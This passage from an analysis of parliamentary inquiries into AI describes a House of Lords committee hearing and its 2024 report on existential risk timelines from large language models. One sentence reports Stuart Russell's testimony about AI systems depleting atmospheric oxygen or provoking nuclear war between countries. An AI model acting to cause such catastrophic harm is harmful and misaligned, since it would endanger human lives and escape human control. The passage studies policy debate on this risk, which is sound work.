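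A peer could learn from this exchange which future development should worry her, although the two witnesses hardly disagreed about the present. Few passages in the three parliaments' texts explain the matter as clearly. The chair had to keep asking to get this explanation, and even she soon moved on because the committee had to cover the nearer risks. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port responded to more vivid scenarios. Russell had just described machines using up the oxygen in the atmosphere, or turning countries against each other until they fought a nuclear war, and Griffiths told him, "It frightened the life out of me."

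Like the Bundestag's commission, the committee then had to agree on a report. *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024, concluded that existential risks would almost certainly not appear within three years and were "highly likely" not to appear within ten. Russell had told the committee that some distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to work out what to do, and that he could not be sure it would take more than 20. The peers' wording is more precise than "experts disagree" and includes a time frame. But a minister used to the intelligence yardstick would take "highly likely" to mean there was still at least a one in ten chance of the risk appearing within a decade, which is probably more than the peers meant.
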